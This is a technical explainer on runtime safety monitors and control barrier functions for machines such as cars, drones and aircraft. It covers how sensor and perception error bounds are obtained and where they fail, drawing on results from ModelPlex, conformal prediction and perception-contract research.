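The researchers generated monitors for five existing models: a water tank, train control, road traffic, a ground robot that avoids obstacles, and the two aircraft. For each model they made one version with sensor uncertainty and another with actuator disturbance, where the value that takes effect may differ from the commanded value by up to a set bound. A car, for example, can detect wheel slip only afterwards, from its change in speed, so the monitor checks whether a disturbance within that bound could explain the movement.

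The hardest step is removing the phrase "there is some true value" from the formula. For a quantity that changes by a known amount, this takes one line, as in the check with 2Δ above. Larger models require specialised algebra software, and the result can be much longer. The table gives the results for the versions with sensor uncertainty. In the simulations, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor detected.

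| Model | Formula size before this step | Formula size after | Proof steps | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 35 | 100 | 1,383 | Precision 0.94, recall 0.93 |
| Train control | 137 | 206 | 3,051 | Precision 1, recall 0.98 |
| Aircraft | 102 | 169 | 11,804 | Precision 1, recall 0.81 |
| Road traffic | 208 | 877 | 22,384 | Not simulated |
| Ground robot | 513 | 10,980 | 152,810 | Not simulated |

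Generating the monitor took seconds for the tank and the train, minutes for road traffic, and more than a quarter of an hour for the robot. These times matter little for safety because the monitor is generated before the machine goes into service, and during operation the computer only puts numbers into a finished formula. But the algebra made the robot's formula more than 20 times longer, which suggests that much richer models could be a problem.

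A recall of 0.81 means that the aircraft monitor missed about a fifth of the violations. This does not contradict the theorems, because a violation here is a departure from the model, and a small one can look exactly like sensor noise. Such a departure is not necessarily dangerous, since the offline proof already covers every true value within the error bound. The simulations are still modest evidence, because they cover only the three smallest models and no physical machine.

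### The sensor bound is still an assumption

Both theorems assume non-faulty sensors, so they still depend on the accuracy premise. A footnote in the 2018 extension leaves that premise to sensor fusion, software that combines sensor readings, detects faults and corrects outliers. The proof doesn't cover this software, so it is part of the trusted computing base. On Qantas 72, an algorithm with the same job combined data from three angle-of-attack units and produced a false angle of 26° from one unit's faulty data.

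Summaries of the result can easily omit the assumption that the sensors are not faulty. The first claim of the patent *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* covers a process in which a successful verdict "guarantees safety". The assumption appears in the patent's description but not in any of its 31 claims.

The monitor can still detect some breaches of the bound. A large enough sudden error makes successive readings inconsistent with the model. A monitor with a model of how fast an aircraft can pitch and a bound of about a degree would have rejected the jump from 2° to 26° on Qantas 72. The rolling estimator can also detect an error that grows slowly, if the readings eventually conflict with every possible history.

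A constant bias causes no such conflict. Suppose the wall is 41 m away and the sensor always reads 5 m too far, while the speed reading is correct. The gate requires 45.9 m to allow acceleration and the sensor reads 46 m, so the car accelerates. A tenth of a second later the reading is 43.99 m, exactly as the model predicts. The gate rejects the next command and the car brakes, but it is only 38.99 m from the wall and needs 40.80 m to stop. It hits the wall at about 4.3 m/s (15 km/h). The model monitor raises no alarm, with or without a rolling estimator, because every reading is consistent with a car 5 m further from the wall. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had a bias of this kind.

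The monitor also can't detect some errors that grow. If the distance error increases by 0.4 m every second and the speed reading stays at 20 m/s, the readings fit a car that is actually travelling at 19.6 m/s. The 0.4 m/s difference is within the speed sensor's error bound, so the monitor accepts the readings. After ten seconds the distance reading is wrong by 4 m, four times the supposed maximum.

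An alarm from the monitor shows that something in the model is false, but not whether the fault is in the sensor, the actuator or the equations of motion. The alarm may also come late, because the model monitor detects a departure only after the plant has moved, whereas a gate can replace a bad command before it has any effect. The extension proves that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had taken over one cycle earlier. The machine needs some margin left to stay safe after the alarm as well, so the original ModelPlex adds a prediction monitor with a limit on how far the plant can depart from its model in one cycle.

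## How much margin restores the guarantee, and what does it cost?

The extended ModelPlex proof doesn't cover how to design a suitable controller. Much of the research on that problem uses control barrier functions. A control barrier function h, such as the distance left before a wall, is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. A filter between the controller and the actuators limits how fast h can fall. The filter lets h fall quickly while it is large, but not at all at the edge of the safe set.

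If the filter has the true state, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero at zero and increases with h. When h reaches zero the right-hand side is zero too, so h can't become negative, and h ≥ 0 is an invariant. The rate of change of h usually has two parts: r(x), the rate without any command, and b(x)u, the effect of the command u. The condition then becomes

r(x) + b(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

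A gate could use this inequality as a certificate and reject every command that fails it. A filter instead replaces a failing command with the nearest one that passes.

### An estimate that reads 0.2 too high

For example, a machine might have a single position x that must not go below 0, and a command u that sets its velocity, so x′ = u. With h = x and α(h) = h, the filter requires u ≥ −x. If the machine starts at x = 1 and the controller keeps pushing it towards 0, the filter slows it more and more, and x approaches 0 without reaching it.

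If the estimate is always 0.2 too high, the filter applies the same rule to the estimate and permits any u ≥ −(x + 0.2). The machine crosses the edge after about 1.8 seconds and settles at x = −0.2, where the estimate is 0.

Requiring u ≥ −(x̂ − 0.2) restores the guarantee if the estimate's error is at most 0.2. The true position is then at least x̂ − 0.2, so any command that passes this test also passes the original test with the true position.

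The margin reduces the space the machine can use. With an accurate sensor, the machine now stops at 0.2 instead of 0. If the sensor reads 0.2 too low, the machine stops at 0.4, so the lost space can be twice the error bound. A robot that has to stay between the walls of a corridor needs a margin on both sides. In a corridor with 1 m of free width, an error bound of 0.2 m confines the estimate to a strip 0.6 m wide, and a bound of 0.5 m confines it to the centre line.

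### The general correction

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this repair to nonlinear machines. They use Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can change per unit of change in the state. Let L_r, L_b and L_α be the constants for r(x), b(x) and α(h(x)). If the true state is within e of the estimate, the left-hand side of the barrier condition can differ between the two by at most e(L_r + L_α + L_b|u|). The filter subtracts this worst case in advance:

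r(x̂) + b(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) − e(L_r + L_α + L_b|u|) ≥ 0.

Any command that passes also satisfies the original condition at the true state. In the example above, r is 0 and b is always 1, so only L_α = 1 remains and the formula gives the same margin of 0.2. In most machines the margin is larger than necessary, because a Lipschitz constant is set by a function's steepest point and the filter applies it everywhere.

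The term with |u| appears when the effect of a command depends on the state, and it can leave the filter with no solution. Suppose a drone flying towards a pillar can move sideways with velocity u. Let h be its squared distance from the pillar's centre minus the pillar's squared radius. If y is the drone's sideways offset from the centre, moving sideways changes h at the rate 2yu, so b = 2y and L_b = 2.

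Suppose the error bound is 0.2 m and the drone's estimated offset is 0.1 m to the right. Moving right seems to add 0.2|u| to the left-hand side, but the correction subtracts 0.4|u|, so every sideways command makes the inequality harder to satisfy. The difficulty is real, because the drone may be up to 0.1 m left of centre, and moving right would then take it closer to the pillar.

If the estimated offset is 0.21 m, the drone is certainly on the right, and a solution exists. But only 0.02|u| of the original 0.42|u| remains after the correction, so the sideways command must be at least 21 times as large as with an exact estimate. The theorem does not account for the limit that the drone's motors place on the size of commands.

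In general, the corrected inequality has a solution if the error bound is smaller than at least one of

|b(x̂)|/L_b and (r(x̂) + α(h(x̂)))/(L_r + L_α).

The first means the filter can reliably determine which direction of command helps, and the second means the machine is safe enough without any command. To check this in advance for every true state, a designer has to halve both limits, because the estimate may be off in the unfavourable direction.

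A filter that finds no solution still has to output a command. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the inequality at a high penalty. The filter then always finds a solution, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer necessarily enforces safety. A proof-checking gate should therefore count any command that needed slack as a failure.

The correction was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within a safe region. With a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured angle, a standard filter let the Segway leave the region, while the corrected filter kept it inside. In a second test, software trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the Segway's position and pitch. The standard filter failed again, with errors of up to 0.183, and the corrected filter succeeded.

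The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly more than the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem didn't apply to that run. The Segway still stayed safe because a worst-case margin is rarely needed in full. The Lipschitz constants are a less visible weakness. The theorem holds only if the values used are at least as large as the true constants, but Dean and colleagues estimated them from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid. This method can underestimate a constant but never overestimate it, because a function can be steeper between two grid points than the line that joins them.

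### A bound from the estimator's equations

One measurement often doesn't determine the whole state. A position sensor, for instance, doesn't measure speed, so the estimator has to estimate speed from successive readings. Control engineers call such an estimator an observer. It simulates the plant while the plant runs and uses each measurement to correct the simulation.

Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, take the error bound from the observer's own dynamics. They assume that the initial error, the disturbances and the sensor noise all stay within known limits. For a suitable observer, the error at time t is then at most M(t), which falls from its initial value towards a floor that depends on the noise and disturbances. If L is the Lipschitz constant of h, the filter keeps

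h(x̂) − L·M(t) ≥ 0.

This implies h(x) ≥ 0, because h can differ by at most L·M(t) between the estimate and the true state. To maintain the inequality, the filter requires

dh(x̂)/dt ≥ −α(h(x̂) − L·M(t)) + L·dM/dt.

The left-hand side describes the motion of the estimate, which the computer can calculate because it runs the observer. Since M never rises, the last term is zero or negative, so a fast observer makes the condition easier to satisfy.

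In the one-dimensional example, suppose M(t) = 0.2e^(−3t). The right-hand side becomes −(x̂ − M) − 3M = −x̂ − 2M. A filter that requires the estimate to fall no faster than −x̂ already satisfies this, as long as the estimate starts at 0.2 or more. Agrawal and Panagou prove more generally that if the observer converges faster than the filter lets the machine approach the edge, the filter doesn't need the value of the bound. This doesn't help with a sensor that always reads 0.2 too high, because M(t) can then never fall below 0.2.

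*Observer-based Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* (Wang and Xu, 2021) uses the same margin and lists several ways to obtain M(t). An interval observer calculates upper and lower bounds on the state, and M(t) is half the distance between them. If the error is guaranteed to shrink exponentially, M(t) is a decaying exponential, but its starting value requires a bound on the initial error. The paper's filter also approximates the effect of estimation errors with a short series of sine and cosine terms. The proof therefore also assumes known bounds on the coefficients and on whatever the series leaves out, neither of which anyone measures directly.

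Agrawal and Panagou first test a simulated machine with no noise or disturbance. The machine measures its position exactly but has to estimate its velocity. A standard filter that uses the estimate lets the machine cross a position limit, while both of their designs prevent this. The second design works with any observer that outputs a set of states containing the true one, and it looks for a command that is safe for every state in the set.

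They tested this second design on a simulated drone with position errors of up to 5 cm, pitch errors of up to 5° and unmodelled accelerations of up to 2 m/s². The drone flew around a circular obstacle that it hit when using the standard filter. They also flew a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, with a planned figure-of-eight path that crossed a physical barrier. The quadrotor stayed clear of the barrier with the new filter, but with the standard filter it slowed down near the barrier and still crashed into it.

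For the real flights, they assumed that the true state was within the estimator's 99.8% confidence interval. Even if the estimator's statistics were perfect, the state would be outside this interval 0.2% of the time, or about seven seconds per hour. They estimated the size of the disturbances while the quadrotor hovered, so they may have underestimated the disturbances when it flew a figure of eight.

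### When the actuators have limits

A Simplex switch can use a margin too. He and Tanaka (2022), in *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems*, replace the unknown value of the barrier function with an upper bound calculated from the plant's input and output. The fallback takes over when this bound gets too close to the limit. In the earlier ellipse example, a switch that used the largest V for any position within 0.2 of the estimate would have handed control to the fallback. He and Tanaka's fallback works directly from the measurements, and their design keeps the command within its limits. But the method covers only linear plants with one input, one output, a known initial state, and parameters in a known range.

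For nonlinear plants, it's hard to find a function h that allows for actuator limits. If h is the distance to a wall, a car 10 m away and approaching at 20 m/s has a positive h, but its brakes can't stop it in time. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* avoids searching for such a function by using a fallback controller. The designers choose a small backup set in which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as slow rotation for a spacecraft. At run time, the filter simulates the fallback from the current estimate for a fixed number of seconds. The simulated path must stay safe and end in the backup set, with a margin at every point.

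The margin has to allow for growth in the initial error. If a machine is controlled by commanding its acceleration, an error in the estimated speed makes the predicted position further off every second. An initial error of 0.2 can become 0.48 after two seconds. For nonlinear plants, a general formula multiplies the initial error by e^(Kτ), where τ is the time since the start of the prediction and K depends on Lipschitz constants of the equations of motion. If K is 2 per second, the error bound grows about 400-fold in three seconds, and a margin that large would rule out almost any motion. A second version of the method gives smaller margins if the fallback makes neighbouring paths converge.

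The fallback also uses the estimate, which is why it braked too gently in the ellipse example. Here, the designers treat the resulting error in its command as a disturbance and choose a fallback that keeps the machine in the backup set despite it. If the filter still cannot find a command that satisfies all its inequalities, the fallback takes over. The proof shows that the fallback is safe and within the actuator limits, so infeasibility reduces performance without compromising safety.

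This stronger result also assumes that the estimation error stays below a fixed bound whenever the machine is in the backup set, and that the equations of motion are exact, with no wind or other disturbance.

The evidence so far consists of two simulations. In one, a machine had to keep its position between −2 and 2 with accelerations of at most 2. The initial error was up to 0.2 and the sensor noise up to 0.02. The machine stayed within its limits, but the simulation had no baseline. In the other, a spacecraft had to rotate no faster than 0.1 rad/s, with an initial error of up to 0.02 rad/s and a main controller designed to push it past the limit. The spacecraft rotated too fast when the backup filter lacked the correction, but stayed within the limit when the correction was added.

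### Collisions, delays and computing time

A filter needs to let the system reach its destination as well as prevent collisions. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares how several filters trade safety against progress. Filters that check the estimate and subtract a margin tend to allow collisions as errors grow. Filters that look for one command that is safe for every possible state tend to hesitate in front of an obstacle, because they can't determine which side to pass on.

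Their first filter, the DMR-CBF, uses the worst case within the error bound for r(x) + α(h(x)), but evaluates the effect of the command, b(x)u, only at the estimate. In the pillar example, it would choose the side that the estimate suggests, which can be the wrong one. Rober and colleagues therefore add a certificate that the computer can check after it has chosen a command. The certificate passes if the command satisfies the inequality by a margin that covers the largest possible error in the command's effect.

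This certificate will mostly cover commands that the filter didn't have to change, even though people need it most when the filter intervenes. When the filter changes a command, it makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality, which leaves no margin. The certificate then passes only if the command's effect can't be worse than the estimate suggests, and near an obstacle the effect often can be worse.

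The second filter, the NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network and has no formal guarantee. The network first learns to imitate the DMR-CBF. Further training on simulated runs then reduces the margin wherever this doesn't lead to violations.

In the main comparison, each filter guided a simulated quadrotor around an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m in 1,000 runs. The error in the state estimate stayed constant during each run. These are the results at an error setting of 0.3.

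| Filter | Collisions | Ran out of time | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no correction | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Adaptive margin at the estimate (R-CBF-QP) | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| One command for all possible states (Duality CBF) | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

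Runs with the NMR-CBF took only about 1% longer than runs with the standard filter, and the runs that the Duality CBF finished took only 4% longer. The Duality CBF's computing time is a bigger problem, because at 45 ms per decision it can make only about 22 decisions per second. By the formula used earlier for failure-free testing, 1,000 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 0.3%.

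Rober and colleagues also tested the NMR-CBF on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. The researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided the obstacles in seven of ten trials with the standard filter and in all ten with the NMR-CBF. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would happen with the standard filter about one time in ten, so the count alone is weak evidence. The recorded paths strengthen the evidence because they show how the drift and the sideways error led to the collisions.

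### Where the bounds come from

Each of these methods needs an error bound from another source, and the bound used in the tests was often less well justified than the one in the theorem.

| Work | Bound in the theory | Bound in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | A known limit for each measurement | Set to 0.2; the largest error was 0.201 |
| Agrawal and Panagou | The observer's equations, with limits on initial error, noise and disturbances | The estimator's 99.8% confidence interval on the real quadrotor |
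| *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* | A known function of time | Calculated for the simpler machine, assumed for the spacecraft |
| Rober and colleagues | A known limit for each part of the state | Set to cover errors that the researchers had added or seen in earlier runs |

If the error exceeds the bound, the theorems guarantee nothing, but the physical consequences vary. In the one-dimensional example, an error of 0.3 with a bound of 0.2 lets the machine settle at −0.1, so the violation is only as large as the excess. The consequences can be worse in the pillar example. Suppose the estimate puts the drone 0.3 m to the right of the centre when it is actually 0.1 m to the left. The filter calculates that moving right is safe for every position within the 0.2 m bound, so it sends the drone towards the pillar.

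A larger bound makes the premise more likely to hold. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 5% of them would exceed 0.2, but only about two in a billion would exceed 0.6, so tripling the margin would be enough to make the premise very reliable. But this calculation relies on the far tails of the curve, where there are hardly any data, and the errors of a badly fitted sensor don't follow the curve at all.

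Even a correct limit on sensor noise may not justify the error bound that a filter uses. In the spacecraft simulation, the gyroscope's readings could be wrong by up to 0.01 rad/s, while the assumed bound on the estimation error fell towards 0.003 rad/s. That bound is plausible if the noise fluctuates and the estimator averages it out. But a constant gyroscope bias of 0.01 rad/s would stay within the noise limit, and the estimator has no other sensor to correct it. The estimate would settle about 0.01 rad/s from the true value, more than three times the bound on which the filter's margin depends.

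## Can a camera and a neural network be given an error bound?

An engineer can bound many of a laser sensor's errors by studying its parts, because a known formula turns the time of the echo into a distance. No such formula connects a camera image to the distance of a wall. The image of a wall 40 m away changes with sunlight, rain and dirt on the lens. A neural network, a program whose settings come from training on example images, learns a rule for turning images into distances, but nobody has a specification for that rule or can list the images on which it fails.

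Verification tools can prove some facts about a network, for example that its output changes by less than 0.5 m if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. But to prove that the network estimates the distance correctly when a wall is 40 m away, engineers would need a mathematical definition of all images that show such a wall, and they use a network largely because they lack that definition.

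The errors also depend heavily on the scene. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that when the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing along it, TaxiNet was right in 964 of 1,056 bright images (91%) and 499 of 1,147 dark ones (44%). These figures count four of the network's possible outputs.

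Some researchers assume a set of possible errors and test the network against it. Others replace the network with its measured error rates, and still others turn errors on test data into a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is an error set that depends on the true state. For a car, it might allow the distance estimate to be wrong by 0.5 m when the wall is 20 m away and by 3 m when it is 60 m away. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, write the contract as a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

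- Conformance: for every state and every environment in a stated range, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- Correctness: the machine meets its safety requirement whichever estimates from M(x) it receives.

If the range includes every state the machine can reach, correctness and conformance together imply that the real machine meets the requirement. Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary tools, because the network is no longer part of the problem, but they can only test conformance.

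A larger M makes conformance easier and correctness harder. Li and colleagues' algorithm searches for a compromise. It fits M to sampled images, then computes every state the machine could reach under that M. If some of those states violate the requirement, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions in which the network does worst, and repeats both steps.

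They applied it to a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 km away. A network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft has to stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. Using 40,000 samples, the algorithm found a range of brightness and sun angles for which it could prove correctness. In that range, 92.4% of the sampled estimates were within the contract. The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings within the range, but in only two of ten outside it. Some of the excluded conditions had nearly normal brightness, but glare from the sun hid the runway points.

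This is useful for showing where the system works, but the safety theorem requires 100% conformance. In the 30 landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates were outside the contract, or about 14 per landing, and a single one makes the theorem inapplicable. The remaining evidence is that all 30 landings succeeded, which shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one landing in ten fails.

A gate has the estimate and must account for every true state that could have produced it, so it needs the contract in reverse. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) train a second network to output this set. Their software picks the most dangerous safe state in the set and gives it to the controller. They prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and if any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less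 dangerous one.

Miao and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where a car had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the raw camera estimates, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 bad-weather scenarios. The correction prevented 33 of these failures and made the trips only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In each of the 12 remaining failures, they found that the true state had been outside the set at some point, which violated the theorem's premise. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

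### Measured error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues accept that TaxiNet makes mistakes and calculate how often those mistakes matter. They replace the camera and network with tables of error rates from 11,108 labelled images. The tables divide position into five categories and heading into three.

| True heading | Network reads straight | Network reads left | Network reads right |
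|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The resulting model picks each estimate at random, using the probabilities in the tables, and the controller acts on that estimate. The program PRISM calculates the exact probability that, within a given number of steps, the aircraft gets more than 8 m from the centre line or turns more than 35° away from it.

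A small part of this calculation can be done by hand. An aircraft that starts on the line and points straight ahead turns right by mistake with a probability of about 0.27, mostly because the network often misclassifies a straight heading as a left one. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. The probability that the controller turns it right again is about 0.037, and in this coarse model the second turn takes it past the 35° limit. The probability of failing in this way within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

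Unlike the contract theorem, this result applies when the network is sometimes wrong. But multiplying the two probabilities assumes that, for a given position and heading, an error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more likely. If a shadow on the taxiway caused the first mistake and always caused the second, the probability would be 27% instead of 1%.

The error rates are also only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but their tool could not compute them for more than four steps within two hours.

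### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data, which the engineers did not use for training, into a bound with a chosen probability. Suppose they drive a car towards a wall 19 times while an accurate laser measures the true distance. For each drive, they record the largest error in the camera's estimate. Sorted by size, the errors in metres are:

0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.9, 3.5

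With N drives and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For α = 10%, this is position 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the bound is 1.9 m. If the next drive is like the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18. This reasoning does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or depend on how the network works. If the speed reading is exact, the gate from the earlier example would now require 42.8 + 1.9 = 44.7 m.

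For α = 5%, the bound is the largest error, 3.5 m. For α = 1%, the bound would be the 20th smallest error, but there are only 19, so there is no finite bound. In general, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 drives to give a finite bound. A failure probability of one in a billion would take about a billion drives, so conformal prediction does not avoid the testing problem that Littlewood and Strigini described.

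The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 drives the engineers might have recorded. For any one set, there is a 42% chance that the bound covers less than 90% of future drives, and an 8% chance that it covers less than 80%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports this effect in an experiment where many predictors built from a single dataset missed the target level.

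The engineers rank only the largest error from each drive, because a 90% bound based on the errors of single images would fail about once a second at ten images per second.

A single bound can be too wide for easy scenes and too narrow for hard ones. If 10% of drives are in fog, a 90% bound could fail on all of them and hold on the rest. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and calculates a bound for each, with failure probabilities that add up to α. It then computes the sets of states the machine can reach if these bounds hold. It proves that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true state stays within those sets at every step up to a fixed time.

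They tested this on a simulated car that estimates its position from images while it rocks back and forth to get up a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. The calibration data were whole runs under the same controller. In both cases, the computed sets were significantly smaller than with an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of state, which makes it easier to prove that a machine is safe. However, regions based on position and speed don't distinguish fog from sunshine.

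### Attacks on the image

An attacker can look for small changes to an image that produce a large error, and such images may never occur in ordinary test data. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a safety filter for this case, which assumes that the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε.

The computer receives only the altered image, but the original must be within ε of it. A verification tool calculates the lowest and highest estimates the network could produce from any such image, so the estimate from the original lies between them. If the network's error on the original image is at most e, extending this range by e at both ends gives a set that contains the true state. The filter passes a command only if it is safe for every state in the set. Otherwise it chooses the command whose worst outcome across the set is least bad.

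The theorem is that a machine that starts in the safe set never leaves it if two further assumptions hold. First, near the edge of the safe set, some direction of command must be safe for all the possible states at once. Second, the set of possible states must be small enough for this to apply, which the computer has to check during operation.

In a simulated taxiing task, an attack with ε = 0.021 drove an unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and the filter needed 0.032 s for each 0.1 s step. The network's images had 8 × 16 pixels, compared with 360 × 200 for Boeing's TaxiNet, and larger networks take longer to verify.

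Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 possible paths, and all of them stayed on the runway. But they constructed these paths so that the true state was always in the calculated set, so the paths test the proof and not the accuracy premise. The theorem assumes the ordinary error bound e, which engineers would have to get from calibration, with all the difficulties above. The limit ε is an assumption about the attacker, and someone who paints a false centre line on the tarmac changes many pixels by much more than 0.021.

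### When the scenes change

All these results depend on the test images resembling the images the camera takes in operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images come from one fixed distribution, and Li and colleagues list changes in the distribution as a limitation of their method. TaxiNet's results on bright and dark images show how much such changes can matter.

Like the weather, the controller changes the scenes in front of the camera. If engineers calibrate a camera with a cautious driver who stays below 10 m/s, a controller that drives at 20 m/s will get blurrier images and probably larger errors. Installing the gate also changes the scenes, because the error bound determines which commands the gate passes, and those commands determine the scenes in which the bound has to hold.

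*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses a similar problem for robots among agents that react to them. Each controller update invalidates the old conformal bound, so the method enlarges the bound in proportion to the size of the update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset for controllers based on barrier functions. This approach works for gradual updates if the designer knows how much a change in the controller can affect the errors.

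It is much less help to a proof-checking gate, which is attractive because it allows any controller. If the bound holds only for controllers similar to the one in the calibration runs, the controller is again part of the trusted computing base. Contracts are better in this respect, because conformance is a claim about every state in a range, however the machine got there. But a measured conformance of 92.4% is again an average over sampled states. In the simulated landings, which visited different states, it was 98.6%. Another controller could spend its time in states where conformance is low.

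Some versions of conformal prediction adjust the bound during operation. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains that these versions guarantee coverage only over the long term, not at each step. A bound with 90% long-term coverage could fail throughout one foggy hour in every ten. Other versions give more weight to calibration data that resemble the new conditions, which requires knowing how the distribution has changed. Camera images have thousands of dimensions, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the necessary quantities are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces.

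### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

One response is to have the machine detect when its surroundings no longer resemble the test data, and then stop or slow down. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. Some check operating conditions such as the weather, some compare the image with the training data, and some try to predict the network's errors directly. Drawing on earlier work, the paper describes unfamiliarity as at best "a rough proxy" for error, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

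Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a monitor that predicts TaxiNet's errors from patterns inside the network that tend to accompany them. When the monitor rejects an image, the aircraft takes another. It rejected 18% of the images and raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76%. It removed 1,143 of the 3,333 images with a wrong heading, or about a third, along with 840 of the 7,775 with a correct one. These figures may understate its value, since its rules target errors of more than 1 m or 5° and the three heading categories are coarse. Still, the monitor missed about two thirds of the wrong headings, so it can't guarantee a bound on the estimate's error.

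Geometry can provide a stronger check. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a monitor that tests whether the runway points found by a network are geometrically consistent with each other. The monitor separated normal images from cases in which the researchers had placed points 184 m in front of their true locations. This is promising for detecting large errors, but the errors were artificial, and points that are all wrong in a consistent way would still pass the check.

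Engineers can also test the model again before they use the machine somewhere new. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build a model like the one for TaxiNet, but with a range for each error rate instead of a single number. They guarantee, with confidence 1 − α in the original data, that the machine completes a run safely with a probability of at least 1 − β. For a new environment, they collect new data and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there still lie within the model's ranges. If the rates do, the probability of a safe run is again at least 1 − β.

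Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target whose position it can only estimate. In four unchanged environments, the calculated confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a constant bias in the estimates, it was zero, so the method separated the two groups perfectly. But the smallest bias in the comparison was 2.45 units, which made the agent fail in half its runs. The researchers left out smaller biases because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model.

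The theorem also requires the error rates to fit the model in every state, but the reported confidence is the median over all states. Nearly half of the states could therefore fit badly without lowering the median. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some states had too little data for a reliable result. More data would help, but collecting it would require measuring the true state in the new environment.

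## Can a gate check the evidence without trusting perception?

If nobody can bound the errors of a neural network, engineers can try to build a gate that doesn't depend on the network's output being correct. The network still controls the machine, but a much simpler program checks its commands against the sensor readings. Most of this work uses LiDAR, a scanner that sends out laser pulses in many directions and times the echoes. Each echo gives one point in space. A point is easier to reason about than a pixel because it is direct evidence that nothing solid stopped the pulse before it got there.

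### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, start from a weakness of the Simplex architecture. (Daniel Jackson is not the Jackson of the turnstile example.) Simplex leaves the software that interprets sensor data in the trusted computing base, and in a self-driving car that software is more complicated and error-prone than the controller. An obvious remedy is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. They considered this and concluded that such a monitor can't have three properties at once:

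- Verifiable: it is small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively.
- Tolerant: it intervenes only when the proposed command is dangerous.
- Sensitive: it prevents collisions in a wide range of typical conditions and doesn't merely make them less severe.

A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. Automatic emergency braking is useful but not sensitive in this sense, because it may brake too late to prevent a crash. A monitor that applies the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which is probably too complex to verify.

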